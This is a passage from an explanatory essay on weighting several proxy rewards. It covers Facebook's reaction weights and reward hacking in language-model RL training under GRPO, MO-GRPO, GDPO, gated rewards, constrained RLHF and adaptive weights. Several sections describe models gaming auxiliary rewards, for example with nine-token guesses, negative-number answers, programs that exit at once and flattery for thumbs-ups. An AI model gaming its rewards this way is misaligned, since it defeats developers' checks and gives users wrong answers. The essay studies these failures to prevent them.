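Milli and colleagues tested their weights for users on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The dataset records how many people in each demographic group reacted to each link, with random noise added to protect privacy. They treated a "love" reaction as worth 1 to the user and valued each of the other five reactions by its correlation with "love". They fitted weights on one month's data and used them to rank the links from the next month that had at least 100,000 views, repeating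 this for each month of 2017.

They compared their weights with weights based on value-faithfulness alone and with those Facebook used at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. Their weights emphasized "love" and "wow" most, and the top-ranked links scored higher on their measure of user value than under either alternative. These links also included less material that fact-checkers had rated false and came from better-quality sites.

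The gain in user value is weak evidence, because the researchers built that measure from the same reactions they used for ranking. The results on misinformation and site quality are more convincing, since neither was used in the fitting. But the test re-ranked links that publishers had written under Facebook's existing weights, so it couldn't show how publishers would have responded to a high weight on "love" or "wow". It therefore supports what the theory says about noise but doesn't test what it says about gaming.

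### Can experts anticipate gaming better than a regression?

When the support firm first announces its bonus, a manager who expects contractors to beg can do better with a rough guess at the weight than with a regression on past data. With m = 1, any weight from 0.49 to 0.68 does at least as well as the one that refitting eventually reaches, and she can use it from the first day.

But she has to judge both which way and how strongly people will respond, because overcorrecting for gaming can produce a larger loss than ignoring it. If she halves the weight to 0.5 and m turns out to be 0.3, the loss is 0.26, compared with 0.09 for the naive weight of 1.

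None of this research measures how well experts make that judgement. Foreseeing a problem also helps only if the organisation acts on it. At Facebook, an employee asked in late 2017 whether heavily weighted reactions would favour controversial posts, but the angry reaction kept a positive weight until autumn 2020.

Experts also tend to treat gaming as all or nothing. Björkegren and colleagues note that a common precaution is to use only metrics that seem stable, which amounts to assuming that nobody can game the chosen metrics and that anyone can game the rest without effort. In Kenya, most behaviours fell between these extremes, and the experiment could measure how hard each one was to game.

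The experts therefore have an advantage only over fitting that treats behaviour as fixed. An analyst who models how people respond to the weights can learn from the first round of gaming. The support firm's regression weight fell from 1 to 0.5 after the first bonuses. Under Frankel and Kartik's model, with equal variances, this implies that m is 1, so the firm could set the weight to 0.59 immediately instead of refitting until it reached 0.68. This inference barely depends on whether good contractors beg more or less than others, since correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 only move the best weight between 0.56 and 0.61. It depends much more on the assumption that begging rises in proportion to the weight, which the firm can test by using a different weight to set bonuses for a randomly chosen group of contractors.

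## When do fixed weights fail in language-model training?

Fixed weights are most likely to fail when a secondary reward is much easier to earn than the main one. Training makes any behaviour that raises the total reward more common, so the model can learn to earn the easy reward on nearly every answer while getting most answers wrong.

### How several rewards become one number

A maths answer might earn one reward for a correct result, another for staying under a length limit and a third for following the required format. Other tasks use scores from a preference model or a rubric, which is a checklist of what a good answer should contain. The developer usually combines these rewards or scores in a weighted sum.

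Many developers then train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO turns each answer's total reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Because the division happens within each group, a weight's effect depends on what else varies in that group.

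Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and the model writes eight answers to a question. Four are correct but long, two are short and wrong, and two are long and wrong. The short wrong answers have an advantage of −0.88, so training makes them rarer. On a harder question, none of the eight answers is correct and two are short. The short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the small standard deviation gives the short answers an advantage of 1.73. They would get the same advantage if brevity had a weight of 1 or 0.001.

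The division can also hide differences between answers. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a group of two answers in which one earns nothing and the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. Leaving out the division would avoid this, but when they tried that on a tool-calling task, a small model got the required output format right 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

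### Normalising each reward separately

Under GRPO, rewards that vary more between answers count for more. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has almost no effect on training.

They found this problem when training small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model wrote English instead of Japanese, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. A judging model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only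 36% of the time.

MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them. This raised the judge's preference for the trained Llama model to 69%, with small gains on both rewards. The method works like standardising the support firm's two proxies, except that it uses a new average and spread for every question. In a similar test on Chinese, GRPO-trained Llama wrote something other than Chinese 69% of the time, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for such answers cut the rates to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, so repairing the reward closed most of the gap.

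GDPO normalises each reward within the group, then normalises the sum across the training batch. The second step keeps the size of the advantages stable when a developer adds rewards. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve maths problems in under 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, the share of answers over the limit fell from 86% to 2% with GRPO and to 0.2% with GDPO. Accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO.

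Both methods give every reward equal influence unless the developer adds weights afterwards. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be wrong if one reward matters more or is more reliable.

Adding a reward also dilutes the existing ones. If all the rewards are uncorrelated and have the same spread, a single reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71 when the developer adds a second reward, and to 0.58 with a third. Something like this may have happened in the April 2025 update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic. OpenAI thought the changes, including a new thumbs-up signal, had weakened the primary reward signal. Its account doesn't give the weights, so outsiders can't calculate how much influence the primary signal lost. Normalising the signals might not have helped, because it could have given the thumbs-up signal as much influence as the primary one.

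### When one reward is easier to earn

Rewards on the same scale can still conflict if one is harder to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study this with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. Each is worth 1 or 0. In their mathematical model, training chooses among three behaviours:

- Doing neither earns nothing.
- Aiming for brevity always earns the brevity reward, and also earns the correctness reward with probability c.
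- Aiming for correctness earns both rewards with probability c. In the remaining cases, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability p and otherwise nothing.

The variable c measures how compatible the two rewards are, and p is the primary success rate. Suppose c is 0.1 and p is 0.9. With equal weights, aiming for brevity earns 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 on average, while aiming for correctness earns 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01. Aiming for brevity therefore earns more, even though it gives a correct answer only 10% of the time, compared with 91% when aiming for correctness.

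Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result for symmetric rules, which treat the two rewards alike and score an answer higher for earning one than for earning neither. If c and p are both below 1, GRPO's average update eventually makes the auxiliary behaviour, aiming for brevity, almost certain, whatever the model does at the start. In the proof, the two behaviours earn the same when both rewards are available together. Otherwise, aiming for brevity always earns one reward, while aiming for correctness sometimes earns none. An answer's advantage rises with its reward, so brevity has the higher average advantage at every stage of training.

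The decline can come late in training. In one simulation, the policy starts out aiming for correctness 45% of the time and for brevity 5% of the time. It aims for correctness more often at first, but after about 10,000 steps it aims for brevity 99% of the time. If the developer's real goal weights correctness at 90% and brevity at 10%, the final policy is worth 0.19, compared with 0.83 for a policy that always aims for correctness.

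In the model, the success rate is fixed, but real training can make a language model better at maths, which narrows the advantage of the easy reward.

### How low must the auxiliary weight be?

A developer could try to prevent this by giving the auxiliary reward a lower weight. Call the weights w_P for the primary reward and w_A for the auxiliary one. The average rewards are then

aiming for brevity: w_A + c × w_P

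aiming for correctness: c × (w_A + w_P) + (1 − c) × p × w_P

Subtracting the second from the first gives (1 − c)(w_A − p × w_P), so the auxiliary behaviour earns more whenever its weight exceeds the primary weight times the primary success rate. The auxiliary weight can be up to 0.9 of the primary weight when the success rate is 0.9, but only 0.2 of it when the rate is 0.2. A weight that is safe for easy questions can therefore be too high for hard ones.

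This limit is exact for plain policy-gradient training, which uses average rewards directly, and for Dr.GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Ordinary GRPO behaves differently. Li and colleagues calculated the largest safe auxiliary weight, as a share of the primary weight, for groups of eight answers and rewards that no answer can earn together:

| Primary success rate | Plain policy gradient | GRPO, mostly aiming for correctness at the start | GRPO, mostly aiming for the auxiliary reward at the start |
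|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | none found | none found |

"None found" means that even an auxiliary weight of a thousandth of the primary weight was too high. At low success rates, many groups contain no correct answer, and dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the effect of the low weight, as in the hard-question example. At high success rates, GRPO can work with higher auxiliary weights than the simple limit allows. If seven answers earn 1 and a short wrong one earns 0.99, the short answer still gets a strongly negative advantage of −2.65.

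Most developers would say that brevity is worthless in a wrong answer. No weighted sum of the correctness and brevity rewards can represent this preference, because it adds the same reward for brevity whether or not the answer is correct. But if a developer thinks a short wrong answer is as good as a long correct one, a model that learns to be brief has made no mistake.

### Experiments on Qwen and Llama models

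Li and colleagues tested these ideas by training Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on hard maths problems. The primary reward was for a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward was for either using fewer than 200 tokens or giving a negative number as the final answer. The negative-number reward imitates a loophole in an automatic grader, since only about 5% of the correct answers are negative.

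The table gives pass@4, the share of new problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
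| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gated rule | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With equal weights and a brevity reward, both models ended up writing about nine tokens, just enough for a guessed number in the required format. With the other auxiliary reward, nearly every answer was negative. The same thing happened in programming when the auxiliary reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. The 1.7B model learned to write programs that exit at once, and its pass@4 fell to zero.

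Lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse but didn't reliably prevent it. On the 1.7B model with the negative-answer reward, Li and colleagues tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Every run ended with nearly 100% negative answers and an accuracy of 2–3%, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone. On the 4B model, however, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked almost as well as correctness alone. The same weights failed on that model when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

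The 4B model was slightly less accurate before training (4.9% against 6.8%), so starting accuracy doesn't explain the difference between sizes. But the 4B model learned more from the correctness reward, reaching 50% when trained on that reward alone. One possible explanation is that its success rate rose fast enough to make the low auxiliary weight safe, but the experiments don't test this.

The set-up may also have made collapse more likely. Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the untrained 4B model used 497 on average, so many of its answers probably hit the limit. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with equal weights had a limit of 4,096 tokens and a brevity reward for answers under 512. It finished with 58% accuracy, compared with 71% when trained for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, its accuracy still fell to 4%.

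Accuracy can collapse even when it doesn't start low. Two Llama models began at 50% and 55% on an easier set of problems, and equal weights with the negative-answer reward reduced both to about 6%. The brevity reward did less damage to the larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which learned to reason within the length limit and stayed between 55% and 62% accuracy.

MO-GRPO failed in all four columns of the table. It had helped with translation, where one reward varied more than the other and normalising corrected this. Here both rewards are 0 or 1, and normalising can make a rare auxiliary success count for more. Suppose six of eight answers are correct but long, one is long and wrong, and one is short and wrong. GRPO with equal weights gives the correct answers and the short wrong one the same advantage, 0.38. MO-GRPO gives the correct answers 0.20 and the short wrong one 0.91. The theorem doesn't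 cover MO-GRPO, which can preserve the primary behaviour in the mathematical model if the rewards are compatible enough.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The gated rule pays the auxiliary reward only when an answer earns the primary one:

reward = primary × (1 + λ × auxiliary) / (1 + λ)

Li and colleagues set λ to 1, so a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a correct short answer earns 1. If no answer in a group is correct, every answer gets 0 and the group has no effect on training, instead of pushing the model towards brevity. In the mathematical model, the gate leads training to the primary behaviour at any success rate above zero and for any positive λ, provided the two rewards don't always occur together.

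Before this paper, Liu and colleagues gave a length reward only for correct answers, and they noted that others had done so earlier. With both weights at 1, their total reward is twice the gated reward at λ = 1, and GRPO removes the factor of two when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Their results also show that weights become more useful after gating. Without the gate, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. With the gate, lowering the weight to 0.25 steadily increased that share, as a developer would expect. The gate also raised GDPO's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

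It matters that correct long answers still earn some reward. When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, training collapsed, as it had with the equally weighted sum. When they required negative answers instead of short ones, the 1.7B model had very little to learn from, because only about one problem in 20 had a correct negative answer.

Even with the gate, training for brevity reduced accuracy. On the 4B model, answers were 44% shorter than with training on correctness alone, but accuracy on a single attempt fell from 50% to 44%. On the 1.7B model, 39% of all answers were still short and wrong, perhaps because the habit of answering briefly carries over to problems that need more work. On the two Llama models, accuracy with the gate was 66% and 63%, compared with 77% for correctness alone, and on the larger model the gate did little better than equal weights.

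### Choosing which reward to trust

The gate uses one reward as an "anchor", a condition that must be met before the others count. To choose the anchor automatically, Li and colleagues train a copy of the original model on each reward alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved, using KL divergence per token on the copy's own answers. The reward that moved its copy least becomes the anchor.

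The reasoning is that exploiting a reward often requires behaviour the original model almost never shows, such as always answering with the same negative number, so it matters that the measurement uses the copy's own answers. On the Qwen models, the auxiliary rewards moved their copies 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did, so the method chose correctness every time.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't prove a reward is trustworthy. If the support firm's assistant already flattered users often, training it on thumbs-ups might move it less than training it on the expert check. The method would then choose thumbs-ups as the anchor. A developer who knows which reward matters most can name it as the anchor and skip the extra training runs.

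The gate also depends on having one primary reward and a sound check. The support firm could reward thumbs-ups only when the expert mark is at least 80, but someone would have to choose that threshold. Flattery would still raise the reward for a good answer, though no longer for a poor one.

### Rubric weights or an overall score?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of combining a rubric's many criteria into one reward. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each one by importance. In the explicit method, a judging model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The weights are set by hand: 1.0 for "essential" criteria, 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and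 gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. The overall score produced the best results. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret and control but potentially brittle and hard to tune.

A weighted sum can score an answer with a dangerous error above one without it. Suppose a medical rubric has two essential criteria, two important ones, two optional ones and one pitfall, for a total weight of 4.9. An answer that fails an essential criterion by giving the wrong dose, but meets all the others, scores 3.9/4.9, or 0.80. An answer that meets both essential criteria and avoids the pitfall, but does nothing else, scores 0.59. A judge giving an overall score can mark an answer down for a dangerous dose however good its style, much as a gate does. The experiment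 doesn't show whether this is why the overall score did better.

The comparison tested only one set of hand-set weights and no fitted ones, so better weights might have closed the gap. The same judging model scored answers in both training and the medical test, which could favour habits that it scores highly. A multiple-choice science test avoids that problem. On that test, training on an overall score given with a rubric beat training on a judge's score given without one by up to 7% in relative terms.

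Much of the benefit may come from the information in the rubric. In a smaller medical experiment, a model trained on a judge's score without a rubric scored 23.9% on the test. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written from the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. A rubric written without the reference answer resulted in 32.0%.

Developers can also use different rewards for different questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a system that automatically checks problems with a definite answer and scores open-ended questions with rubrics. Training on both kinds of reward worked better than training on either alone. Good writing can't make up for a wrong answer to a maths problem in this system, because it uses rubrics only for open-ended questions.

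## Do weights that change during training do better?

Weights that change during training have beaten fixed weights in several experiments. But many of the rules that change them use no information about the target outcome, so they can't lower a weight because its signal has stopped tracking that outcome. Adaptive rules respond to one of three things:

- The target outcome: the rule compares each proxy with new outcome labels, as refitting and multiplicative weights do.
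- A threshold: the rule lowers a proxy's weight once its score reaches a set level.
- Training progress: the rule looks only at the rewards' own scores, and usually raises the weight of those that are low or have stopped improving.

Suppose flattery starts to raise the support firm's thumbs-ups without solving more problems. A rule that uses phone calls can lower the weight on thumbs-ups once the calls show this. A threshold can also help if the firm has used phone calls to find the point where more thumbs-ups stop meaning more solved problems. A threshold that a manager guesses reflects only her judgement. A progress rule would react the same way to a rise in thumbs-ups from flattery as to one from better answers.

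### Stopping at the proxy point

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested thresholds based on outcome data in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, which is, to their knowledge, the first study of overoptimisation in composite reward models. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. METEOR measures how closely the model's line matches the wording of the real one, allowing for synonyms. The intent reward is 1 if a classifier finds the same intent in both lines, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

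The target outcome was an average of six other metrics. Three compared the wording with the real line, and three measured diversity, for example by vocabulary size. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics because they would show a Goodhart effect with both rewards, so the experiment can test a remedy for overoptimisation but can't show how common the problem is.

To find the proxy points, they trained models on each of the two rewards separately and plotted the outcome against that reward. Both curves rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to all the runs to predict the outcome from the two rewards together. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from the peaks of the two separate curves.

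Peaks found separately can be misleading because the rewards interact. Suppose the support firm's customers will read 500 words of explanation or follow ten numbered steps, but not both. Training on length alone would give a proxy point of 500 words, and training on steps alone would give one of ten steps. An answer that reached both limits would be too long. The two rewards may also be correlated, so a run meant to raise one also raises the other, and its peak reflects both changes.

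### How the weights adjust

The method asks the model to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour while each reward reaches its proxy point. In mathematical form, training maximises

closeness + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

Closeness is the negative of the KL divergence from the original model, v is a reward's current average, and θ is its proxy point. Each μ is a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as that reward's weight. The multipliers change throughout training:

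new μ = old μ + step size × (θ − v)

The proxy point for intent was 0.48, so the multiplier rises if the average intent score is 0.40 and falls if the score is 0.50.

To keep the multipliers from growing too large, Moskovitz and colleagues converted each one into a weight between 0 and 1. With two rewards, closeness to the original model gets a weight of 2 minus the sum of the reward weights. Multipliers of 2 and −2, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, which leaves 1 for closeness. If both rewards are above their thresholds and both multipliers are −2, closeness gets 1.76 and training mostly pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Updates to the multipliers needed little or no momentum, which carries over part of earlier changes, because a weight could otherwise stay high for too long after its reward reached the threshold.

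These weights enforce an inequality constraint, which requires a reward to be at least θ. Once the reward passes θ, its weight drops towards zero, but nothing pushes the reward back down if training on the other reward keeps raising it. An equality constraint requires the reward to equal θ. Its weight can range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight lets training lower a reward that has risen above θ.

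An equality constraint with a threshold of 500 words can therefore handle the earlier example, in which answers improve up to that length and then get worse. Every constant weight failed there, but under the constraint the weight can be positive below 500 words and negative above.

### Constraints against tuned fixed weights

Equality and inequality constraints both produced better outcomes than fixed weights, and the equality constraints did slightly better than the inequality ones. The comparison was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues picked the best fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. Under the inequality constraint, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain the small difference.

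Not every form of constraint helped. One version maximised the weighted sum of the rewards while trying to keep each reward below its proxy point, and it did worse than the other two. Its multipliers could swing widely during training. The mathematical guarantee for this kind of method covers only the average over training, and it holds only under simpler conditions than those of a language model.

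The thresholds also had to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made the outcome improve faster at first but level off sooner. Setting them 10% too high led to worse results because training kept pushing the rewards past their useful range. Thresholds from the joint surface worked better than those from the two separate peaks.

A fixed weight that works well for a short training run may cause overoptimisation in a longer one. Moskovitz and colleagues tuned fixed weights and the equality version for 128,000 steps, then trained with both for three times as long. The equality version was more stable in the longer runs.

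Ten preliminary runs of 128,000 steps require 1.28 million steps in total. To reduce this computation, Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for thresholds within a single run of 256,000 steps. They trained the model to reach one pair of thresholds, measured the outcome, and used the Nelder–Mead method to choose the next pair. Nelder–Mead keeps a small set of candidates and repeatedly replaces the worst one. The search achieved strong results with far less computation, although in one run it settled on a local peak instead of the best one. They caution that only a small range of threshold pairs was achievable, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good pair.

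This search would take the support firm much longer. The researchers could compute their outcome immediately, and they allowed at most an eighth of the run for each pair of thresholds. The firm would have to wait a month for phone calls after testing each pair, so eight pairs would take at least eight months.

The evidence comes from one small model with two rewards and no human ratings. A higher outcome score didn't guarantee a sensible reply. In one randomly chosen conversation, a patient described a sore throat and a headache. The model with inequality constraints asked, "What's wrong with your food?", while the one with equality constraints asked about a fever.

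### A steady proxy with a changing outcome

A threshold controls the proxy's value but not how the model reaches it. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they used the constrained method as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with reward models of three sizes and measured the "true" score with a larger one. The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the true score kept changing. They conclude that the proxy score alone may not show when overoptimisation begins. They also found the constrained method unstable.

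The same thing could happen at the support firm. Suppose it holds thumbs-ups at 60%. If the assistant gains one thumbs-up through flattery for each one it loses by solving fewer problems, the share stays at 60% while the outcome gets worse. The weight won't change, because the proxy is still at its threshold.

Dai and colleagues' own method discourages the model being trained from using words that would be unlikely at that point in the reward model's training data. They had found that the reward model agreed with the larger reward model on 75.9% of comparisons when answers resembled that data, but on only 58.1% when they didn't. A proxy score is therefore weaker evidence of quality when the answer is unlike that data. Their method achieved the highest true score with all three reward models.

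This test counts against using a proxy threshold alone, but it isn't a direct test of adaptive weights. Each run used only one reward model, so the method had no rewards to balance against each other. Dai and colleagues also compared the constraint with a method they had designed.

Many developers already set a target for the KL divergence. The training program raises the KL penalty's weight when the divergence is above the target and lowers it when the divergence is below. This limits how far the model moves, but if developers choose the target without outcome data, they can't tell from it where a proxy stops being useful.

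### Giving more weight to rewards that lag behind

Progress-based rules try to stop easy rewards from crowding out hard ones. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%, as the model learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers.

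Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), calculates three numbers for each reward:

shortfall = softplus(5 × (average across all rewards − this reward's average))

volatility = 1 + this reward's standard deviation / its average

stagnation = softplus(−5 × this reward's recent change)

Softplus is ln(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. AMRP multiplies the three numbers and rescales the products so the weights average 1. It uses running averages, so a single unusual batch has limited influence.

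At step 40, accuracy averaged 0.09 and the other two rewards averaged about 0.94. If all three are pass-or-fail and have stopped changing, the formula gives these weights:

| Reward | Average | Shortfall | Volatility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | 2.89 | 4.18 | 2.87 |
| Format | 0.94 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.22 | 1.25 | 0.06 |

Accuracy therefore gets 96% of the total weight. If the model later became accurate and its formatting got worse, the weights would shift back towards format.

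Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP with fixed weights and with two simpler rules from earlier work. One raises the weight of low-scoring rewards, and the other raises the weight of rewards that have recently improved. The table gives average scores on three sets of maths problems.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
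| Fixed, equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, 2:1:1 in favour of accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| More for low-scoring rewards | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| More for improving rewards | 51.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP had the highest accuracy but the lowest mean of any trained model. It therefore suits a developer who mainly wants correct answers, but if all three goals matter equally, as the equal weights imply, it did worse than keeping the weights fixed. Yuan and colleagues explain that harder problems need longer reasoning, so more answers reach the length limit before the model finishes them in the required format.

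Much of AMRP's advantage arose because equal weights made the model less accurate than it had been before training. AMRP's lead over equal weights shrank from 23 points to 5 with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. With PPO, another reinforcement-learning method, the lead was 3 points. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare AMRP with training on accuracy alone or with a gated reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the weights was necessary.

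The results also come from single runs. Average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7% across the 12 combinations of settings tried. The default settings gave the highest figure, which may therefore be partly luck. On the hardest problems, AMRP beat the next-best rule by 14 percentage points, but that test had only 30 distinct problems, so the difference amounts to about four problems.

AMRP improved both rewards when models had to answer questions with citations. With equal weights, models learned to cite relevant documents without answering the question. In one example, the answer in the documents was Rob Davies, but the model wrote a well-cited description of a government department instead. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AMRP raised the correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and the citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. In a third task, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and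 coherence were closely correlated, AMRP added only about half a point.

For both of these tasks, the final scores came from the same measures as the training rewards, so they show that AMRP raised its rewards but not whether users would prefer the answers. Of the two simpler rules, giving more weight to low-scoring rewards worked better on the citation task, while giving more weight to improving rewards worked better on maths with the Qwen model. There is therefore no general case for favouring the lowest-scoring reward.

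### Progress towards a set target

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JudgePanel*, used a rule called AdaReward to train a language model that judges other models' answers. The judge can write out a discussion between several imaginary evaluators before giving a verdict. It earns separate rewards for a correct verdict, a useful discussion, a sensible decision about whether to hold one, and the right format.

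Each reward has a target, such as 0.95 for verdicts and 0.99 for format. Every five steps, AdaReward calculates how far the reward's average is below its target and updates the weight:

proposed weight = old weight × (1 + a × gap)

new weight = 0.3 × old weight + 0.7 × proposed weight

The constant a is 0.5 when the reward is below its target and 0.1 when it is above. The verdict reward's weight starts at 5. If that reward averages 0.70, the gap is 0.25, the proposed weight is 5.63 and the new weight is 5.44. If the average stayed at 0.70, the weight would reach 9.9 after 45 steps, close to its upper limit of 10.

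AdaReward lowers weights much more slowly than it raises them. A perfect format score of 1 is only 0.01 above its target, so the format weight falls by 0.07% per update. At that rate, the weight would take about 990 updates to fall from its starting value of 2 to its lower limit of 1. AdaReward therefore reduces the influence of an easy reward mainly by raising the weights of the others.

With GDPO training, adaptive weights raised the judge's accuracy from 89.7% to 91.3% on the RewardBench benchmark and from 85.0% to 87.5% on RM-Bench. With GRPO, the gains were 2.5 and 1.7 points. These are useful improvements, but Qian and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

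Like Moskovitz and colleagues' method, AdaReward has a threshold for each reward. But Qian and colleagues chose these thresholds themselves rather than finding the point at which each reward stops being useful. AdaReward also puts a lower limit on each weight, so no weight can fall to zero. It uses human labels to determine whether a verdict is correct, but not to check whether the other rewards are still helping.

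Other progress-based rules use different information. *SAW* (2026) uses only each reward's average and standard deviation within a batch. It aims to stop small fluctuations in nearly perfect rewards from outweighing rewards the model is still learning to earn, and reports improvements in tool use and summarisation. When user preferences aren't available, *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) estimates how much each reward contributes to overall performance using gradients, which show how training on that reward would change the model.

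### What if the lagging reward is broken?

A reward can stay low because the task is hard or because the reward is faulty. Giving more weight to a lagging reward can help the model learn a neglected skill if every reward is valid, but it increases the fault's effect on training if the lagging reward is faulty.

Suppose the accuracy checker in the maths example breaks and passes 9% of answers at random. Its average is still 0.09, its standard deviation is the same and it isn't improving, so AMRP still gives it a weight of 2.87. If the three rewards are uncorrelated, the broken checker accounts for 42% of the variation in total reward under equal weights, and more than 99% under AMRP. In just over half of all groups of eight answers, at least one would pass by chance, and training would usually make any answer that passed more likely, whether or not it was correct.

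AMRP's volatility term makes this worse, because random errors increase a reward's standard deviation. Least squares instead gives noisier proxies less weight, but it needs outcome labels to distinguish noise from real differences between answers. The volatility term can still be useful when the rewards are sound. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, where a reliable checker scored the answers, removing the term reduced accuracy from 60.7% to 56.3%.

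A reward that the model can game creates a different problem. Suppose the support firm's expert marks average 80 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and half of users give a thumbs-up. With marks rescaled to run from 0 to 1, AMRP would give thumbs-ups a weight of 1.69 and the expert check 0.31, which strongly encourages flattery. If flattery then raises thumbs-ups to 90% and the expert marks stay the same, the weight on thumbs-ups falls to 0.93. By then the assistant has already learned to flatter, and the weight would have fallen just as far if the extra thumbs-ups had been honest praise.

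Progress-based rules can help when the faulty reward is easier to earn than the others. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models quickly learned to earn a worthless reward for answering with negative numbers. With accuracy at 3% and nearly every answer negative, AMRP's formula would give that reward less than 1% of the total weight. This reduction might still come too late, because Li and colleagues' mathematical model suggests that even a tiny weight can be too high under GRPO once correct answers are rare.

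Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues tested how their rule responds to a deliberately corrupted reward. A simple test would replace one reward with random scores, or reverse some of its judgements, and compare fixed and adaptive weights on an outcome that the corruption didn't affect. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP "does not validate the rewards themselves" and say it can't replace human evaluation or careful reward design.

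Limits on the weights would prevent some of the damage from a faulty reward. Suppose a bug in AdaReward's discussion reward kept its average at 0.3. That reward's weight would rise from 2 to 3.9 within 25 steps, but the upper limit of 4 would stop it from dominating the verdict reward, whose weight can't fall below 3. However, the lower limit of 1 would keep the faulty reward in use until someone checked its scores and removed it.

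## How can judgement and data be combined?

A designer can combine judgement with data by averaging hand-set and fitted weights, by constraining the fit, by treating hand-set weights as evidence of what people want, or by planning for the worst case among the goals consistent with what is known. These methods all guard against errors in the data, but they can stop the data from correcting an error of judgement.

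### Shrinking fitted weights towards hand-set ones

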